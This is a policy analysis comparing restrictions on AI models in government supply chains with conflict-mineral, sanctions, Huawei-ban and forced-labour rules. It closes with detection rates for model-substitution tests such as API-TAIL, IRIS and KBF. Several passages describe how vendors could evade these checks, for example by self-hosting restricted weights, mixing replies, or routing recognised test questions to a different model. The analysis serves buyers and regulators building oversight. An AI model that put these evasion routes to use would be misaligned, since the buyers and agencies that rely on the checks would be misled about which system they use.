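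The buyers' checks missed the problem even though they worked as designed. According to PureSource News, the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson compared the smelters that Global Witness named with its own records and found two in its supply chain, both on the list of conformant smelters. Ericsson said it does more than check the list, and asked to meet the investigators.

Global Witness relies heavily on smugglers' accounts and does not trace a particular batch of ore to a particular phone. It says only that conflict coltan may have reached companies such as Microsoft, Sony and Nvidia. 何 (2026) reports in *剛果衝突鈳鉭鐵礦疑流入科技巨擘供應鏈 影響索尼、微軟、輝達產品* that ITSCI insists its system works and that a rival scheme, Better Mining, denies tagging conflict coltan. However, Rwanda's recorded exports were more than 2.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2021, which fits the smugglers' accounts.

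If the account is right, the false information entered the supply chain before the ore reached the smelter, so an auditor reviewing the smelter's purchases would have found complete paperwork. Global Witness also objects, in allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026), that industry helped design, finance and run the systems that failed.

An audit of AI hosts could go wrong in the same way if it examined only documents. The host of Summary Pro could show an auditor an inventory that lists Llama as the parent model and is signed by whichever company retrained it. But the auditor can also run a lineage test on the model's weights, which stay on the disk. A smelter's auditor can't do the same, because ore loses its identity in the furnace. The nearest equivalent for minerals is a "geoforensic passport" for gold, which compares the metal's composition with samples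 from known mines.

### How errors accumulate between the host and the agency

In the vehicle-records chain, four hand-offs separate the host from the agency. If each is 90% reliable, independently of the others, the agency gets an accurate answer about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561). The result depends heavily on how reliable each company is and how far away the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Each hand-off 80% reliable | 90% reliable | 97% reliable |
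|---|---|---|---|
| Tier one | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Tier two | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Tier three | 51% | 73% | 91% |
| Tier four | 41% | 66% | 89% |

Each hand-off would have to be more than 97% reliable for the agency to be right 90% of the time about a model at tier four.

A large contractor also has many suppliers to ask. If 30 of the prime contractor's 600 hosted AI services at tier four run a restricted model, and each hand-off is 90% reliable, the agency can expect to hear about 20 of them. The other ten will be hard to find if the failures look like clean answers, which they often will, because a contractor can certify compliance after a reasonable inquiry that finds nothing. The SEC's form, by contrast, at least lets a company admit that it could not determine the answer.

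The number of suppliers also helps explain the poor results for minerals. One of GAO's sources said a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across its tiers. If each independently gave an accurate answer 99% of the time, the chance that all 1,000 answers were accurate would be about one in 23,000. So even a company with unusually diligent suppliers could be unable to vouch for all its products.

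Hand-offs aren't really independent, because one careless subcontractor can make the answers about all 30 services below it unreliable. This doesn't change the average, but it clusters the failures, which makes them easier to find with a few spot checks. A lie at the bottom of the chain is worse, because the agency will receive a false answer even if every company above passes it on accurately.

Honest AI suppliers could well make more accurate declarations than mineral suppliers. Somebody at the vendor or the host chose the model and can name it, whereas tantalum arrives inside a part that a manufacturer bought for other reasons. The summariser also runs on only one model or a few, while the tantalum can be a blend from dozens of mines. But a host can replace a model overnight and make last month's accurate answer false, whereas the metal in a finished phone stays the same.

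An agency could also borrow the smelter method and ask each supplier for the host's name instead of an assurance about the model. The name could still be lost or changed in the same hand-offs between suppliers, but unlike an unsupported statement of "no restricted models", it gives the agency someone to contact. The agency can ask the host whether the vendor is a customer, which will usually reveal a wrong name.

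### Which companies could serve as AI's smelters

For this to work as it does with minerals, most AI models would have to pass through a limited number of companies that could check them. There are several candidates, and a supplier can avoid each of them:

| Possible checkpoint | What it can observe | How a supplier can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository, such as Hugging Face | Downloads of each file | Copy the weights from somebody else |
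| Cloud company that rents out bare machines | Who rents which chips, and for how long | Buy the machines |
| Inference host with a catalogue | The weights it loads and the accounts that use them | Rent or buy machines and load the weights itself |
| Developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic | Its own customers' accounts | Buy through a reseller |

A model repository is a much worse place to check models than a smelter is to check ore, because a supplier needs to download a model only once. Every tonne of tantalum ore has to be smelted, but a supplier that downloaded R1 from Hugging Face in 2025 can make any number of copies without returning to the site. The repository could still help honest users by recording which models each model was derived from and attaching a warning to those known to derive from restricted models.

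A cloud company has a continuing relationship with its customer, but it supplies computing, which looks much the same whichever model the customer runs. It could inspect the customer's disks only if the contract allowed it. Confidential virtual machines, which make hardware attestation possible, would also stop the company from reading the model in memory.

The inference host is the closest match to a smelter. It loads the weights, so an auditor could examine every model in its catalogue and publish a list of conformant hosts, as RMAP does for smelters. One audit would serve all the host's customers. This would probably be enough for the vendor that never asked what Summary Pro was, since the audit would identify the model without the vendor having to investigate.

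A vendor that wants to hide R1 can avoid such a host by running the open-weight model on its own machines. R1 has 671 billion weights, so a copy compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 336 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight modern GPUs. One of the Llama models that DeepSeek retrained can run on a single chip. Smuggled coltan, by contrast, still has to enter a smelter, even with false papers, because nobody can make a capacitor out of raw ore.

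In 2014 the Commerce Department gave Congress a list of all known conflict-mineral processing facilities worldwide. Nobody could draw up a similar list of AI inference hosts to audit, because any company with a suitable server can become a host in an afternoon.

Claude is easier to monitor because ordinary use requires an account. A prime contractor could ask a vendor to let Anthropic confirm whether the vendor has an account. This check would miss a reseller's account and would not show what the vendor used Claude for.

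A buyer could create its own control point by requiring in its contracts that all inference on its data run on approved hosts, much as some manufacturers accept metal only from conformant smelters. Honest vendors would move their work to those hosts, and a vendor that still ran R1 on that data on a private server would be breaking a specific, clear term.

The agency could then look for discrepancies in quantity, such as the surge in Rwanda's coltan exports. It knows how many inspection reports it sent, so if it sent 10,000 in a month and each contained about 25,000 word fragments, the approved host should have billed the vendor for roughly 250 million fragments. A bill for 20 million would suggest that most of the reports went to another machine. A determined vendor could also send every report to the approved host and discard the summaries, but it would then be paying for two models. The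 agency would also need the vendor's permission to see the bill, which it would have to secure in the contract before the work began.

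## What sanctions, the Huawei ban and forced-labour rules show about liability

A company that files a conflict-minerals report can admit that it doesn't know where its tin came from and keep buying it. Three other American laws carry penalties for what distant suppliers do, and they differ widely in how they treat a company that didn't know. Under US sanctions, the government can fine the company even if it didn't know. Under the ban on Huawei equipment, an honest answer based on the company's own records is usually enough. Under the forced-labour law, customs keeps the goods out until the importer proves where they came from.

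### Strict liability under sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US economic sanctions. It can fine a company under strict liability, which can apply even if the company did not know, or have reason to know, that it was doing something prohibited (OFAC, *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control*, 2026). Under a similar rule for AI, the prime contractor in the vehicle-records chain would be liable if the host at tier four ran R1, regardless of any forms its suppliers had signed.

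Ignorance still affects the size of the fine. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017) set a starting amount that depends mainly on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself before the government found out. To decide whether a case is egregious, OFAC looks mostly at recklessness and at what managers knew or should have known. It also considers whether a company arranged its business to avoid knowing, which would be relevant to a contractor that told its staff not to ask about models.

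OFAC doesn't require a compliance programme, but it treats companies with effective ones more leniently. Its 2019 framework lists five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The risk assessment should cover suppliers as well as customers. The framework also lists common causes of past violations, including screening software that missed sanctioned countries because of spellings such as "Habana" or "Kuba". A search of suppliers' records for "DeepSeek" would likewise miss a host that had renamed the model Summary Pro.

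### The e.l.f. Cosmetics settlement

Between April 2012 and January 2017, e.l.f. Cosmetics, a California company, imported 156 shipments of false eyelash kits from two suppliers in China. About 80% of those suppliers' kits contained materials from North Korea. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for January 31, 2019* (2019) describes how the company missed this for almost five years.

e.l.f. examined its suppliers' production processes, raw materials and finished goods, but it was checking quality, and eyelashes from North Korea could pass those checks. OFAC judged its sanctions programme "either non-existent or inadequate". When e.l.f. discovered the problem, it reported itself.

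The shipments were worth $4,427,019. In an ordinary case that a company reports itself, the base penalty is half the value of the transactions, which comes to $2,213,510. Other answers to OFAC's two questions would have produced much higher figures:

| | e.l.f. reported itself | e.l.f. did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $2.2 million (the actual base) | About $7.8 million |
| Egregious case | $20.4 million | $40.8 million |

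The $7.8 million is an estimate based on e.l.f.'s average shipment of about $28,000. OFAC's schedule sets the penalty for an ordinary, unreported violation by the size of the transaction, and a shipment of that size falls in the $50,000 band. The figures for egregious violations are half the legal maximum and the full maximum.

OFAC then settled for $996,080, which is 45% of the base and less than a quarter of the value of the goods. It counted in the company's favour that its staff did not appear to have known about the materials, that the eyelash kits were a small part of its business, that it had no recent penalties, and that it cooperated. It counted against the company that the money may have reached the North Korean government and that a large importer should have taken more care. OFAC doesn't say how much weight it gave each factor.

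After the discovery, e.l.f. began auditing the country of origin of its materials and asking suppliers to sign certificates of compliance. It also checked payments for materials and reviewed suppliers' bank statements, so it no longer relied only on what suppliers told it.

The software subcontractor in the vehicle-records chain could easily make e.l.f.'s original mistake. It would probably check that the summaries are accurate, the service is fast and the inspection reports stay private, and R1 could pass all three checks. e.l.f.'s remedy of checking bank statements would help less here, because they might show a vendor's account with Anthropic but not a downloaded copy of R1. The closest equivalent would be to look at the vendor's account with its host and ask the host for the digest of the file it loads.

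e.l.f. was strictly liable throughout those five years, but that did not make it look for the problem. It changed its audits only after it found the problem. This is only one case, however, and OFAC publishes the cases in which companies failed, so a company that traced its materials and dropped a supplier in time would not appear.

### A supplier with false papers

In May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to pay $275 million over gas it had bought from a trader in Dubai. According to OFAC (2026), the trader claimed to supply gas from Oman and Iraq, but the gas came from Iran. Adani bought 35 cargoes between November 2023 and June 2025, and American banks processed $192 million in payments for 32 of them.

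Unlike e.l.f., Adani had a compliance process. For every cargo, it reviewed the shipping papers and the ports the ship had visited, and checked the ship, its operator and the seller against OFAC's list. None of them was on the list at the time, and no document mentioned Iran. But the violation concerned the origin of the gas, which a list of sanctioned parties doesn't show. A contractor that screened only the ownership of an AI host could miss R1 in the same way, because a wholly American host can run it.

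OFAC concluded that Adani had reason to know the trader's gas was Iranian. The documents for the first cargo showed fully refrigerated propane loaded at Sohar, Oman, a port with no facilities for exporting it. Certificates of origin were numbered out of sequence, and the price was suspiciously low. At least four times, Adani learned that others suspected the gas was Iranian. It reviewed the documents again, accepted the trader's assurance and apparently suspected that competitors had started the rumours.

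OFAC called the case egregious, and Adani had not reported itself, so the base penalty was the legal maximum of $384 million. The final figure was lower mainly because the company investigated thoroughly once the allegations became public, cooperated and rebuilt its compliance programme. The two settlements show how much warning signs can cost:

| | e.l.f. | Adani |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the transactions | $4.4 million | $192.1 million |
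| Settlement | $1.0 million | $275 million |
| Settlement per dollar of transactions | $0.22 | $1.43 |
| Did the company report itself? | Yes | No |
| Did it have reason to know? | OFAC did not find that it did | Yes |

After the case, OFAC advised importers that relying only on a supplier's documents and warranties "may be insufficient". Under a rule like this, a signed certification would not protect a contractor that had ignored evidence that the certification was false.

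AI services can show similar warning signs. A vendor might say it runs a text-only model when its service also reads photographs of brake pads. It might name a model whose training ended in 2023 when its summaries mention a 2025 recall, although the service could have looked the recall up. The subcontractor could notice either sign without a fingerprinting tool. Price is a weaker clue for AI than for gas, since the reseller charged full price for a model that may not have been GPT-5.

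### The 50 percent rule

A sanctioned person can also hide behind a company with a different name. OFAC's 50 percent rule extends sanctions to any entity that is at least 50% owned by sanctioned persons, directly or indirectly, even if the entity isn't on a sanctions list. OFAC adds their stakes together, so the rule covers a company in which two sanctioned investors own 25% each.

Sanctions pass through a chain of ownership one link at a time, so multiplying the stakes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a sanctioned investor owns half of a holding company, which owns half of an AI developer. The investor's economic share of the developer is only 25%, but the first stake puts the holding company under sanctions, and the holding company's stake then puts the developer under sanctions too. A buyer therefore has to know the owners at every link.

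The rule's advantage is certainty. An investor with 49% and a great deal of influence falls outside it, at least as lawyers have long understood it. But a sanctioned person can also work out exactly how much to sell. In March 2026 OFAC published guidance on sham transactions, in which a sanctioned person gives up property on paper but keeps control of it. The warning signs include transfers to relatives, transfers close to the date of the sanctions and needlessly complicated company structures.

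The law firm Davis Polk argues that this guidance weakens the bright-line rule. The firm says OFAC now seems to weigh all the circumstances, including who directs a company, without explaining how a buyer could clear a suspicious structure. In related cases, OFAC penalised firms that had relied on legal advice based on the published rule.

A threshold for derived models, based on the restricted developer's share of the training compute, would have a similar weakness. If the limit were 50%, a vendor could keep training a restricted model until the original share fell to 49%, and only the vendor would have the records. Regulators would probably then add exceptions for sham retraining, and buyers would lose the clear answer that made the threshold attractive. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to multiply shares across generations or judge each generation separately, and the two methods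 can give opposite answers about the same model.

### What section 889 asks of contractors

Section 889 of the defence act for 2019 restricts equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It has two parts, which Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the interim rule for the second part, sets out:

| | Part A, from August 2019 | Part B, from August 2020 |
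|---|---|---|
| What agencies may not do | Buy the equipment, or services that depend on it | Hire a company that uses the equipment |
| Does use outside government work count? | No | Yes |
| Which suppliers does it bind? | Every tier | The prime contractor only |

Under Part B, a bidder must state whether it uses the equipment or any service that depends on it as a "substantial or essential component". It may answer no if a reasonable inquiry finds no such use, and again the inquiry need not include an audit. A false answer breaches the contract and can lead to its termination.

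A bidder that answers yes needs a waiver. It has to justify the extra time, list all the banned equipment in its supply chain and present a plan for removing it. The rule's drafters expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks and told agencies they could reasonably award the contract to another bidder instead. A contractor that searched hard could therefore lose the work to a rival that searched less and truthfully reported finding nothing. An AI ban enforced through the same kind of representation would create the same incentive to search less.

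Contractors also worried about how far "use" extended. *What is Section 889?*, from the defence industry association NDIA, warned that the ban might cover a contractor whose internet provider used Huawei equipment. The interim rule largely confirmed this. Its drafters decided that the law's exception for services that connect to another company's network protects agencies, not contractors. The Rural Wireless Association had estimated that the law would affect at least a quarter of its carriers.

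The government could not enforce all of this at once. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence extended waivers for two years, to the end of fiscal year 2022.

The cost of compliance is only partly known. The agencies estimated that contractors would spend $813 million in the first year just reading the new rules. Most of that estimate came from assuming that 387,967 registered companies would each spend 20 hours on the representation at $94.76 an hour, or about $1,900 per company. The agencies had no reliable data on what the inquiry itself would cost. The $5 billion programme for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment doesn't show this either, because it reimburses phone companies under a different law.

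Restrictions on AI models could follow either part of section 889. The FASCSA clauses that restrict Claude resemble Part A because they reach every tier but cover only work on the contract. A rule like Part B would forbid a prime contractor from using Claude at all. This would be easier to check, since any Anthropic invoice would show a violation and nobody would have to work out which team had used the model. But it would also ban harmless uses such as writing advertising copy, and the check would stop at tier one, three tiers short of the host.

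### What agencies found in their own buildings

There is little public evidence on how well contractors have complied, but there is some on how well agencies can find the equipment themselves. GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026) examined six departments with intelligence branches. Four reported no banned equipment on their computer networks. The Pentagon found three devices in a December 2025 scan, and the Energy Department found one possible device.

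An earlier search suggests treating those low numbers with caution. In 2019 the Pentagon made a list of the surveillance cameras and recorders at its facilities and found more than 300 devices from the five named companies connected to its network. The total rose to about 1,500 when it also counted devices from known subsidiaries and from other companies that had disclosed selling banned products, so the five names alone had identified only about one device in five.

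GAO did not ask departments to include subsidiaries in their 2025 searches, because no authoritative public list of them exists. Officials added that any list would soon be out of date as companies changed names and owners. So the departments may have removed nearly everything, or their searches may have missed equipment sold under other names.

The Pentagon judged more than 40% of the 300 devices to be high risk because they were in secure areas, but in 2021 officials could not agree on what to do and took no further action. The department has since required its branches to identify every device on their networks by September 2026.

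A government list of models known to descend from R1 would go out of date even faster than a list of Hikvision's subsidiaries, because anyone can create a new descendant.

Criminal investigators uncovered the best-known deception. In 2019 the Justice Department charged Aventura Technologies, an American company, with selling Chinese surveillance equipment that it claimed to have made itself. The Treasury learned from the investigation that it had some of this equipment in its buildings. Aventura pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud in March 2024, more than four years after it was charged. These charges rest on older laws against lying to customers, which would apply equally to a vendor that passed off R1 as its own model.

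### The forced-labour presumption

Under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs presumes that certain goods involve forced labour and bars them unless the importer proves otherwise. The presumption covers goods made by companies on a US government list and goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a Chinese region where the government has forced Uyghurs and other minorities to work.

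An importer can respond by showing that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or to a listed company, or by accepting the connection and proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work. The second route is so demanding that customs granted no exceptions in the law's first two years. The importers that got their goods released used the first route, which for a cotton shirt can mean producing records from the farm, the gin that separates fibre from seed, the spinner, the weaver and the sewing factory.

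By August 2025, customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion and refused entry to more than half of them. Goods from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, where factories assemble solar panels and electronics from Chinese materials, made up much of that value. The law therefore affects suppliers several tiers from the importer, so importers have had to trace materials their direct suppliers did not make.

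Some companies responded by dividing their supply chains. Several large solar manufacturers began using polysilicon, the raw material of solar cells, from outside China in panels bound for the United States, while still selling panels linked to Xinjiang elsewhere. American importers got panels with weaker links to forced labour, but it is less clear how much this reduced forced labour overall. A divided supply chain would be enough for an AI ban that protects the buyer's own systems. A host could serve Llama to defence customers and R1 to everyone else, as long as it kept the two apart.

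An agency receives AI summaries over the internet, so there is no port at which to stop them. It could instead refuse to accept or pay for a service until the supplier identified the model and host and supplied evidence, such as an attestation report with an approved digest. Customs can also use a region and a list of companies to decide which goods to stop. R1 can run anywhere, so a presumption against every unidentified model would catch thousands of honest vendors whose hosts refused to answer. An agency could limit the presumption to cases with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a match in a lineage test or a vendor's refusal to name its host.

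### Testing cotton for its origin

Paperwork can be false, so some importers and customs officers also test the cotton. The main method measures isotopes, which are lighter and heavier forms of the same chemical element. The mix of oxygen and hydrogen isotopes in water varies with climate, altitude and distance from the sea. A cotton plant builds its fibre partly from the water it takes up, so the mix in the fibre reflects local conditions. A laboratory compares the mix in a shirt with the mix in samples from known fields.

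Testing the cotton plant's own DNA can identify the species, and sometimes the variety, but farmers grow the same varieties in many countries. If the DNA in a shirt labelled as Pima cotton belongs to another species, the label is wrong, but the test doesn't show that the cotton came from Xinjiang. Some producers spray a synthetic DNA tag on the fibre at the gin, and a laboratory can test the finished shirt for that tag. Finding it confirms that the shirt contains tagged cotton, though it may also contain untagged cotton.

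In tests between December 2022 and May 2023, US customs found that 13 of 86 samples (about 15%) were consistent with cotton from Xinjiang. Two testing companies, Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences, later sampled 822 products from retailers and found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19%. More than half of the products that tested positive had labels claiming the cotton was American. Neither set of products was a random sample of imports, and the two companies sell such tests. Still, the results suggest that false claims about origin persisted despite the paperwork and the presumption of guilt.

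Blending limits what an isotope test can detect. In an invented example, cotton from one American region averages 32 on an isotope scale, cotton from Xinjiang averages 28, and samples from a single region commonly vary by 1 either way. A blended shirt has a value roughly in proportion to its ingredients:

| Xinjiang cotton in the shirt | Calculation | Expected value | Does it stand out from American cotton? |
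|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 32.0 | No |
| 10% | 0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 32 | 31.6 | No |
| 50% | 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 32 | 30.0 | Yes |
| 100% | 28 | 28.0 | Yes |

The 10% shirt would be illegal, because the law applies to goods made even partly in Xinjiang, but its value is normal for American cotton. A mix of cotton from two other countries could also average 30 without containing any from Xinjiang. Real tests reduce these errors by measuring several elements at once. Dyeing and bleaching can disturb the signal, and cotton from places with similar climates can give similar results. Commercial laboratories generally keep their reference samples private, so outsiders can't easily check their error rates.

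Model fingerprinting has close counterparts to most of these features:

| Testing cotton | Testing a model |
|---|---|
| Reference samples from known fields | Recorded answers from known models |
| Blending fibres from several farms | Merging models, or sending only some requests to a restricted one |
| Dyeing and bleaching | Retraining, or adding hidden instructions |
| Regions with similar climates | Models from the same family |
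| A DNA tag added at the gin | A digest signed by the developer |

A model tester has some advantages over a cotton tester. Anyone can download R1 and collect as many reference answers as they like, whereas reference cotton has to come from fields in Xinjiang, where the authorities restrict outside access. The model tester can also question the same system a thousand times. But once a laboratory has a shirt, the supplier can't change the cotton in it, while a vendor might recognise test questions and send them to a different model.

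### How each rule treats ignorance

The rules differ most in what happens to a company that doesn't look:

| | Sanctions | Section 889, Part B | Forced-labour law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what? | The government shows that a prohibited transaction took place | The government shows that the contractor's statement was false | The importer shows where the goods came from |
| What if the company honestly didn't know? | It can still face a fine, usually a smaller one | Usually nothing, if it made a reasonable inquiry | It loses the shipment |
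| Who bears the cost of missing evidence? | Mostly the company | Mostly the government | The importer |

An invented contract shows how this affects a company's decision. Suppose a prime contractor sells a summarising service, and there is a 5% chance that the host runs a restricted model. If it does, the government has a 10% chance of finding out and imposing a $2 million penalty. Under strict liability, the expected cost of not checking is 0.05 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $10,000. A fingerprint test for a few dollars is worth buying, but a $50,000 audit of the host is not. If the government tested enough services to raise its chance of finding out to 60%, the expected cost would be $60,000 and the audit would be worth buying too.

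This may help explain e.l.f.'s five years of inattention to the origin of its eyelashes. A severe penalty has little effect on a company that doesn't expect anyone to check. The same would be true of AI suppliers, so cheap tests that an agency can run itself could strengthen strict liability more than a larger fine would.

Under a rule like section 889, the same contractor would search only its own records, because looking further would cost money and a discovery could lose it the contract. Under a presumption, it could lose the full $1 million unless it produced evidence, even though there was a 95% chance that the host was innocent. It would no longer benefit from not knowing, so it would have to investigate or find a host that could prove which model it ran. However, a small host with no confidential-computing machines might lose customers without having done anything wrong.

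Strict liability also leaves open who finally pays. A prime contractor could require its subcontractor to cover any fine, and the subcontractor could ask the same of the vendor. But the vendor's standard terms probably limit what it owes to a few months' subscription fees, so the subcontractor would bear the loss even though it knew less about the model than the vendor did.

An agency could reduce this mismatch by following OFAC's treatment of companies that report themselves. It could halve the penalty for a contractor that tested its services, found a restricted model and reported it promptly, and keep the full penalty for one that ignored a warning. The agency would also have to let the contractor keep the job while it replaced the model. Otherwise, a contractor that found R1 at tier four could still do better by saying nothing.

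## How far outside tests can be trusted

Lower penalties for contractors that test and report make sense only if the tests are reliable. An honest vendor could lose its contract over a false alarm, and a false pass wrongly reassures the agency. Most published detection rates come from the researchers who designed the test, and many were measured on models running under known settings, but a supplier's model runs with hidden instructions and undocumented settings, behind other companies' software.

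### Early results with compressed and mixed models

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods of catching a host that swaps models. They trained text classifiers, programs that guess which model wrote a passage, on 10,000 samples from each version of four models. Earlier researchers had used such classifiers to tell different models apart about 98% of the time. In distinguishing a model from a compressed copy of it, the classifiers were right only 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

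Asking the models about themselves didn't help. They could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

The trouble with compressed copies hardly matters for a ban based on who made the model, because compression doesn't change who made it. It matters more if a supplier mixes replies from a banned model with replies from a permitted one. Cai's team ran the model equality test, which compares a supplier's replies with a trusted copy's, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama after replacing some of its replies with a compressed copy's. With one reply in five replaced, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an unaltered model. R1's replies would differ from Llama's much more than a compressed Llama's do, but mixing would make that difference harder to detect too.

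Cai and colleagues also found that honest hosts return different replies from the same model. They put 100 questions to two small models on several commercial services, with randomness turned off, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. A test therefore has to allow for some difference, and it will miss more substitutions as that allowance grows.

### Allowing for differences between honest hosts

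*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off. Hosts that serve identical weights can still return noticeably different text. Some set a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, while others rule out the least likely words. A host may also penalise words the model has already used, or add its own instructions before the customer's text. Hosts usually don't document these choices.

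Such settings shift all of a host's replies in much the same way. A substitute model that answers one request in ten produces a few very odd replies and doesn't affect the other nine requests. API-TAIL corrects for the general shift and then counts the odd replies that remain.

The tester needs the claimed model's weights. If the summarising vendor in the vehicle-records chain says it runs Llama, the tester collects one reply to each of about 200 prompts and has its own copy of Llama calculate how likely each word fragment was. The surprisal of a fragment is −log(p), where p is its probability, so unlikely fragments have high surprisal. Each reply then gets a standardised score:

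z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation of the total

Llama's own probabilities at a given temperature determine the expected total and the standard deviation. Replies that Llama wrote should score around 0, and few should score above 3.

In an invented example, a reply has 20 places where Llama would write "worn" with a probability of 90% and "thin" with a probability of 10%. Llama would write "thin" twice on average. The scores depend on the temperature that the tester assumes:

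| Times the reply contains "thin" | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

At temperature 1.58, Llama writes "thin" about 20% of the time, or four times per reply. If an honest host used that setting and the tester assumed a temperature of 1, the typical reply would score 1.5 and some would look suspicious. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. For this host, that would be about 1.58. A reply with seven uses of "thin" would then look ordinary, but one with twelve would still stand out.

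The last step is to count the replies that score above 3. Even an honest host will produce some, because a repetition penalty or an added instruction doesn't act exactly like a change of temperature. To set a limit, the team ran each claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated 2,000 audits of each. For every configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceeded no more than 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. With 200 requests, the limit was five to eight such replies, depending on the model and the length of its replies.

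### Results on commercial hosts

The team tested API-TAIL on 26 commercial endpoints that served Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B in an ordinary way. It raised a false alarm in well under 1% of audits for most endpoints, and in 6.9% for the worst one.

To measure detection, the team mixed real replies from other models with replies from the claimed one. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10% of them, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These are the results when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B:

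| Model answering 10% of requests | Detected with short replies | Detected with long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last setting, the detection rate with long replies never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the older model.

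The DeepSeek row is the most encouraging for a buyer enforcing a ban. API-TAIL also detected DeepSeek every time when the claimed model was Gemma. When DeepSeek answered only 5% of requests, detection ranged from 56% to 96% across the two claimed models and two reply lengths. The failure with the older Qwen matters less, because a rule against Chinese models would cover both releases. But the study didn't include the Llama models that DeepSeek retrained, which are also close relatives of the model a vendor might claim to use.

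An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. But it requires the model's weights, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could use it to check whether a model claimed to be Claude or GPT really is.

The low false-alarm rates exclude unusual hosts, which is a more serious problem for the vehicle-records chain. When an otherwise honest endpoint added its own instructions, API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Nearly every finished product, including any summarising service, adds instructions. The software subcontractor at tier two has never seen them, so it can't correct for them and would probably get a false alarm. The vendor at tier three wrote them and could include them when it scores the host's replies. API-TAIL is therefore better suited to a vendor checking its host than to a customer checking its vendor.

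### Checking a claim and searching for a banned model

API-TAIL only checks whether a service runs the model its supplier names, so a mismatch doesn't show which model is running. A match doesn't rule out a restricted model either, because the named model may itself be restricted. For example, if the host gave a tester the weights of Summary Pro, its retrained R1, the service would pass because it does run those weights.

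A search for a banned model has to start from the banned model instead. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a system called IRIS that compares a service with a library of known models. IRIS repeatedly asks for random numbers or strings, which models are bad at producing, and looks for each model's habits in the answers. If two models share the work, it also estimates their shares:

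substitute's share = (observed rate − honest rate) / (substitute's rate − honest rate)

A tester can estimate what share of requests an undisclosed model is answering from the rate of answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. For example, a vendor might claim to use Llama but send some requests to R1. If 2% of Llama's answers and 60% of R1's would be unusual for Llama, and the tester sees 20%, then R1 is answering about 31% of requests ((20 − 2) / (60 − 2)).

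In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected a substitute 85% of the time on average when it answered 30% of requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough. If the substitute isn't in the library, IRIS can give only a minimum for the share of requests it answered. IRIS also detects differences that are irrelevant to a ban. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, because they had compressed it differently or used different software.

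Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, look for a signal that such differences affect less. KBF asks for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that the claimed model always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. It then counts how often the supplier's system answers differently. The tester needs only the developer's official service, so KBF works for closed models.

The team compared KBF with older tests on five models set up like finished products, with instructions for roles such as customer support and, in some cases, retrieved documents to consult:

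| Test | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions detected out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| Model equality testing | 29 | 60 |

A method tends to do well in experiments run by the team that developed it, so the zero needs independent confirmation. The poor result for model equality testing is easier to believe because Mei and colleagues reached a compatible one. When they widened that test's limits to allow for honest settings, its false alarms fell below 1%, but it no longer detected any substitution at 10%.

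KBF also checks a claim, but a buyer might be able to use it to look for Claude instead. In one experiment on four models, each reproduced 84–93% of its own recorded answers, while the other three reproduced 44–79% of them. An unnamed "proprietary engine" that reproduced 90% of Claude's recorded answers would deserve a closer look. Fang and colleagues didn't test this use, and a model trained on Claude's output might share some of those answers.

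### When few suppliers use a banned model

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 suppliers with Stemma, which looks for mistakes inherited from a restricted model, and 20 of them use a model descended from R1. At the rates Zhang and colleagues reported, the test detects 87.8% of the 20, or about 18. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, or about ten. The agency then has about 28 flagged suppliers, and the test can't show which ten or so were wrongly flagged.

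The chance that a flagged supplier is really using the model is therefore about 64%. That figure depends heavily on how common the model is:

| Suppliers using the model, out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged supplier uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 176 | 8 | 96% |
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
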